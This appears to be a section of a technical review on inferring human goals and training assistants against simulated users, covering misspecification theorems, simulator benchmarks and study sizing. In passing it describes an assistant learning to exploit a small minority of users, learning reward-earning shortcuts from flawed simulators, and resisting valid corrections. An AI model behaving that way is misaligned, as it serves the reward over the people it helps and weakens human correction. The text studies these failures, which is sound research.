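No human model will be exact, so a designer needs to know whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives one discouraging answer and one encouraging one. Both assume that the observer picks the goal θ̃ that makes the recorded actions most likely, and that the data would identify the real goal θ* if the model were right.

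The discouraging result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any recordings and any human model, people's true behaviour could be arbitrarily close to the model and the inferred goal could still have a squared error of more than half the maximum. The proof relies on behaviour that differs from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

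The encouraging result needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if making a goal more important has made an action less likely, making it more important still can't make the action likely again. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's real behaviour and the model's predictions, in the situations that people reach. The constant *c* measures how strongly the assumption holds. Halving D halves the bound, so every improvement in the human model improves the guarantee. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some simple navigation tasks violate the assumption.

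Their experiments agree with the encouraging result. In one, they trained a network to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander, then tried to infer the network's target landing site. The error shrank as their model of the player became more like the network. But they had to infer only one number, the position of the landing site, so the experiment provides little evidence about goals with many parts.

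*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses which errors a model can tolerate with unlimited data. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. A model that assumes Boltzmann rationality still ranks every policy correctly if its β is wrong, but not if it makes any other error. If the goal is only to find the best policy, the Boltzmann model tolerates any behaviour in which people take every action sometimes and the best action most often. For example, if a traveller repeatedly chooses between two flights, the model can still identify the better one when the traveller picks the wrong flight 40 per cent of the time, but not when the rate is 60 per cent.

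*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures how far the inferred goal can be from the true one when the model of behaviour is wrong. The distance between two goals runs from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they are opposites. If the model's discount factor γ or its rules for how the world responds to actions are even slightly wrong, there is no guarantee of a distance below 0.5. For any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the goal, including Boltzmann rationality, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour rules out any guarantee of a distance below 1.

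A small error in γ can matter when the amounts involved are large. Suppose a plan brings 990 points today and costs 1,000 tomorrow. Someone with γ = 0.98 values it at 990 − 980 = 10 and chooses it over an alternative worth 5. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 would calculate the plan's value as 0 and conclude from the choice that the person dislikes the alternative. If the plan brought 9.9 points and cost 10, the same error would change its value by only 0.1.

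The guarantees of Skalse and Abate thus fail partly because they cover every conceivable goal, including ones with huge gains and losses that nearly cancel out. Their measure also ignores how much a person cares, so two people who barely prefer opposite options count as complete opposites, although confusing them would do little harm. Skalse and Abate are right, though, to criticize Hong and colleagues for measuring distance between the numbers that describe a goal, since two goals can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders.

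Restricting the possible goals could rule out the worst cases, but only if the real goal remains on the list. A short list may leave out some of the principal's concerns, which Milli and colleagues found to be a problem, while a long list makes small errors in the human model more likely to matter.

### Knowing the goal in training

These theorems apply when the assistant works with real people. The simulator is then its model of humans, and every difference between the simulator and people is a misspecification. The theorems don't limit what the assistant can achieve with a simulated principal, because the environment scores it on the stored goal. The training score can't reveal the misspecification, since it is highest when the assistant fits the simulator's habits exactly.

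Even a correct model of a person may not be enough to identify their goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an observer who must work out which of two goals a person has. If every action that is best for the real goal is also best for the other, the observer can't become certain by watching the person act, even if the person is perfectly rational. Only a question, or a more deliberate signal from the person, can show which goal is real.

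A designer can give the assistant a reason to ask questions by pairing principals, as with false beliefs, so that people with different goals send the same message. If some travellers who say "€150" could pay €200 and others couldn't, no fixed correction works for all of them, and asking is worth the interruption unless nearly all of them mean the same thing.

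## Testing the simulated principal and the trained assistant

A designer can find many faults in a training setup before paying anyone to try the assistant. The table lists the main checks, cheapest first.

| Check | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the simulator's messages with its script | It makes the planned mistakes and few others | Whether people make those mistakes |
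| Compare the simulator with recordings of people | It writes and reacts much as people do | Whether practising with it helps an assistant |
| Pair the trained assistant with simulators it has never met | The assistant has learned more than one simulator's habits | Whether people differ from all the simulators |
| Pair the trained assistant with people | It helps those people with those tasks | Whether it helps other people, or with other tasks |

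### Planned mistakes and accidental ones

Jain and Sandhu's benchmark, UserProxyBench, covers the check that takes the least effort. For each customer-service task, a language model reads the customer's private script and writes four to eight pass-or-fail criteria, each tied to a quotation from the script or its guidelines, and another model reviews them. The first model then grades each conversation without being told which simulator played the customer. A simulator's score is the share of conversations in which it meets every criterion. This standard is strict because, with an average of 5.7 criteria per task, a simulator that met each one 97 per cent of the time would pass only about 84 per cent of conversations. The seven simulators scored between 60 and 86 per cent.

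The assistant's reward cannot replace this check, because simulated customers broke the script in 24.4 per cent of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. The agent's success rate was 52 percentage points lower on average when customers strayed from their goal, but only 4 points lower when they gave information too early, which happened far more often. In successful conversations, getting information early saved the agent about one tool call, so an assistant trained with these customers would earn the full reward with less practice at gathering information.

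Other slips make the reward wrong by causing the agent to fail through no fault of its own. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, describes simulated callers who hang up before the agent can act, or who repeat a request the agent has already fulfilled and so cause a duplicate change in the database.

Such a slip can teach the assistant the wrong behavior during training. Suppose a script contains no order number, and the simulated customer invents one whenever the assistant asks. The assistant looks it up, finds nothing and rightly refuses to go on, so it gets a reward of 0. In another attempt it doesn't ask, finds the order by name and gets a reward of 1. Training will teach it not to ask for order numbers, although real customers would have given the right one or admitted that they didn't have it. More training strengthens this habit, because the simulated customer invents a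 number every time the assistant asks.

This is the best argument for a simulator that never departs from its script. However, it applies only to unrecorded mistakes. The designer can script a wrong order number, store the right one, and have the customer reread the receipt when the assistant reports that the number doesn't exist. The assistant can then succeed by asking and checking. The environment should log each planned mistake, so that the designer can report how many occurred and how many conversations contained an unplanned one. If many unplanned mistakes follow the same question from the assistant, the script needs an answer to that question.

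Accidental errors can be rare. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), two annotators checked 194 conversations and found only 4 with errors that could make even a correct agent fail, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 5 per cent. *AppWorld-UL* reports 4 wrong replies out of 312, or 1.3 per cent, but at that rate about 12 per cent of conversations with ten replies would contain at least one wrong reply.

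Long scripts are harder for a simulator to follow. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), a simulator failed 137 of 500 workflows with the baseline method and 34 with the paper's own. Half of the baseline errors consisted of skipping steps, doing them out of order or switching to a fallback too soon. In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search medical records, omitted details caused 41.8 per cent of the errors that forced a conversation to be run again. Correcting one error sometimes introduced another. An accidental omission can look exactly like a planned one, so researchers can distinguish them only by checking the log.

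A program should do the checking wherever possible. Jain and Sandhu compared the actions that simulated phone customers took with the actions their tasks required. The customer missed a required action in 54 of 658 conversations, but the language model judge had passed 23 of those 54 on every criterion.

### Resemblance to people

A simulator can follow its script perfectly and still not behave like a real person. In *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure how closely simulated users resemble people, regardless of whether the task succeeds. They took 795 real conversations from four public collections, had a language model summarize each user's goal, and had six models play the users. Three of their measures concern vocabulary, such as the share of different words in a 50-word stretch, and show how many standard deviations the simulated user is from the human average. For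 the other three, a language model judges how human the user seems.

The scores depend heavily on which model is the judge. With GPT-4o as the simulated user, the average score for similarity to the real person ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 across judges. A simulated user can also seem more human while following the real person's goal less closely. When Hathidara and colleagues replaced the full summary with a short topic phrase, Claude 4 Sonnet's score for passing as the human rose from 0.62 to 0.84 on one collection, while its similarity to the real person fell from 0.21 to 0.19. They also warn that the summaries may smooth over incoherent behaviour, which a designer of mistaken principals would want to keep.

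In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) also test whether simulated users lead to the same verdicts on assistants as people do. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents and then rated the assistants. They replayed the tasks with simulated users and had a language model rate the assistants. When the simulators had simple prompts, these ratings correlated with people's at 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Detailed profiles of the real users raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. In maths, the profiles also cut the simulators' average message from about 90 words to 24, closer to the human average of 16. But the simulators often failed to reproduce grammar errors and sentence fragments.

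For maths, the simulator agreed best with people's ratings when the student profile described only how the student interacts, and less well when the profile also covered what the student understood. A simulator can therefore rank assistants fairly well without copying students' misunderstandings, so a high correlation with people's ratings is no evidence that it makes human mistakes.

### Damaging simulators on purpose

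Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested the measures used to evaluate user simulators. They took real sessions in which people had agents build things such as apps, games and documents, and replayed each one with a normal simulated user and with one they had deliberately damaged. The ten kinds of damage included changing the user's goal, deleting requirements, stating every requirement at the start, diagnosing the agent's bugs, approving broken work and favouring one agent. They counted a set of measures as detecting the damage if at least one measure gave the damaged replays reliably lower scores than the normal ones.

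The measures adapted from SimulatorArena detected six of the ten, as did those from SWE-Together, a benchmark for coding agents. Those from VISTA, a simulation toolkit, detected five, and the index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* detected none. Some scores were higher for damaged groups. For example, VISTA's best measure rated a group in which every user approved broken work above an undamaged group about 99 per cent of the time.

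Zhou and colleagues then built their own set of measures, which compares rankings of agents, the behaviour of whole groups of users, and the goals, requirements and manner of individual users. It detected all ten kinds of damage, but the same team chose the damage and designed the measures, which makes the result less impressive. Detecting an average difference is also easier than identifying individual damaged conversations. When the team set their best measure for individual replays to accept 5 per cent of the damaged ones, it accepted only 10 per cent of the undamaged ones. Their group measures also failed to identify groups in which up to half the users approved broken work. This matters for training because Williams and colleagues found that an assistant can learn to exploit a minority of 2 per cent of users.

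Even undamaged simulators approved poor work. In one session, a simulated user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered both images, while another only wrote prompts that the user could paste into an image generator. The user called both results "perfect". An assistant scored on this user's approval would score no higher for making the images than for writing the prompts.

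The team also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, and none was best on all three levels. The larger version of MIMESIS, by Phan and colleagues, came last with an overall score of 51 out of 100, against 70 for the best. It received only a goal, whereas several of the others received a full profile of the user, so the comparison may be unfair.

None of the ten kinds of damage corrects a user's false beliefs or removes their contradictions. A designer could add a test that does, by replaying the same sessions with every belief made true. If a realism score stays the same, it is not evidence that the simulated mistakes are human-like.

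People can also help judge how closely a simulation matches them. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), users of coding agents read replays by simulated versions of themselves and mark each message. Some said that their simulation was wordier than they were, or kept insisting on something they would have dropped. The same method could show which of the simulation's false beliefs the users really held.

### Unfamiliar partners and warning signs

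The designer can test the trained assistant with simulators that weren't used in training. Suh and colleagues point out that scores are comparable only between assistants tested with the same simulator, because assistants score higher with some simulators than with others. Their results also support using long conversations. When they tested with a fine-tuned user, the gap between their best assistant and one trained with a role-played user widened as the conversation went on. The gap stayed about the same when they tested with a role-played user.

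The test partners should differ in the mistakes they make as well as in the model behind them. They should include principals who make no mistakes, principals who make a kind of mistake absent from training, and principals who sound mistaken but are right. These tests can reveal signs of a bad setup.

| Warning sign | How to test for it | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises only with the training partner | Test saved versions of the assistant with other simulators throughout training | The assistant is learning one simulator's habits |
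| The assistant asks questions whether or not it needs to | Compare how often it asks after complete and incomplete requests | Every practice request lacked something, or questions cost nothing |
| The assistant resists valid corrections | Pair it with principals who sound mistaken but are right | Too many principals in training were wrong |

Testing with only one kind of principal can hide the last two. For example, an assistant that asks a question after 90 per cent of incomplete requests and 88 per cent of complete ones would seem careful to a designer who tested it only on incomplete requests.

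Passing these tests doesn't prove that an assistant will help people. One assistant trained by Suh and colleagues scored much better with unfamiliar simulators than it had before training, but people didn't like it any better.

### A study with people

To find out whether simulated false beliefs help, a designer could run the following study:

1. Train two assistants that differ only in whether their simulated travellers sometimes hold false beliefs.
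2. Give participants a goal without giving them the words for it. M R and colleagues did this by showing people a photograph to describe. A traveller could receive a calendar with an appointment in Lisbon on Friday evening.
3. Give half of the participants, chosen at random, an outdated page that says the fare is refundable, and the other half a correct page. Explain this to them afterwards.
4. Assign the assistants at random without telling participants which one they have.
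5. Have a program record whether the participant ends up with a suitable ticket, and count unwanted actions such as purchases they didn't approve.
6. Register the main comparison in advance and report the difference with a 95 per cent confidence interval, allowing for the fact that one person's conversations resemble each other.

The analysis should include failures that participants caused. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that agents succeeded with people 61 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent after excluding failures attributed to the user or the test environment. That adjustment helps in judging an agent's other skills, but here it would exclude the cases that the training is meant to improve.

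### How many conversations are enough

Suppose one assistant really succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the other 36 per cent. The number of conversations needed with each assistant is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (its power). The result is 7.85 × 0.4404 / 0.0036, or about 960 conversations with each assistant. If each person has six conversations with one assistant, and the correlation between their results is 0.1, the study needs 1.5 times as many.

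The live study of evolved personas had success rates close to these but only 239 chats, or about 120 for each agent. A study of that size has a 17 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The measured gap would have to be at least about 12 points to be statistically significant, so any positive finding would overstate the true gap by a factor of about two or more. About one such study in six would find the worse assistant ahead.

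A test that focuses on the people the training should help needs many fewer conversations. If one traveller in five holds a false belief, and training raises success with those travellers from 30 to 60 per cent, the overall gain is only 6 points, which is harder to detect. A comparison of mistaken travellers alone needs only about 40 conversations with each assistant. The designer should classify participants as mistaken by the page they received, not by what happened in the conversation, which the assistant can influence.

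Checking that the training does not harm accurate travellers takes more data. If both assistants succeed with them 30 per cent of the time, ruling out a drop of more than 5 points requires about 1,320 conversations with each assistant. Adding the conversations with mistaken travellers brings the total to 2,720. Dou and colleagues paid $5.33 for each tutoring conversation with a person, and at that price the whole study would cost about $14,500.
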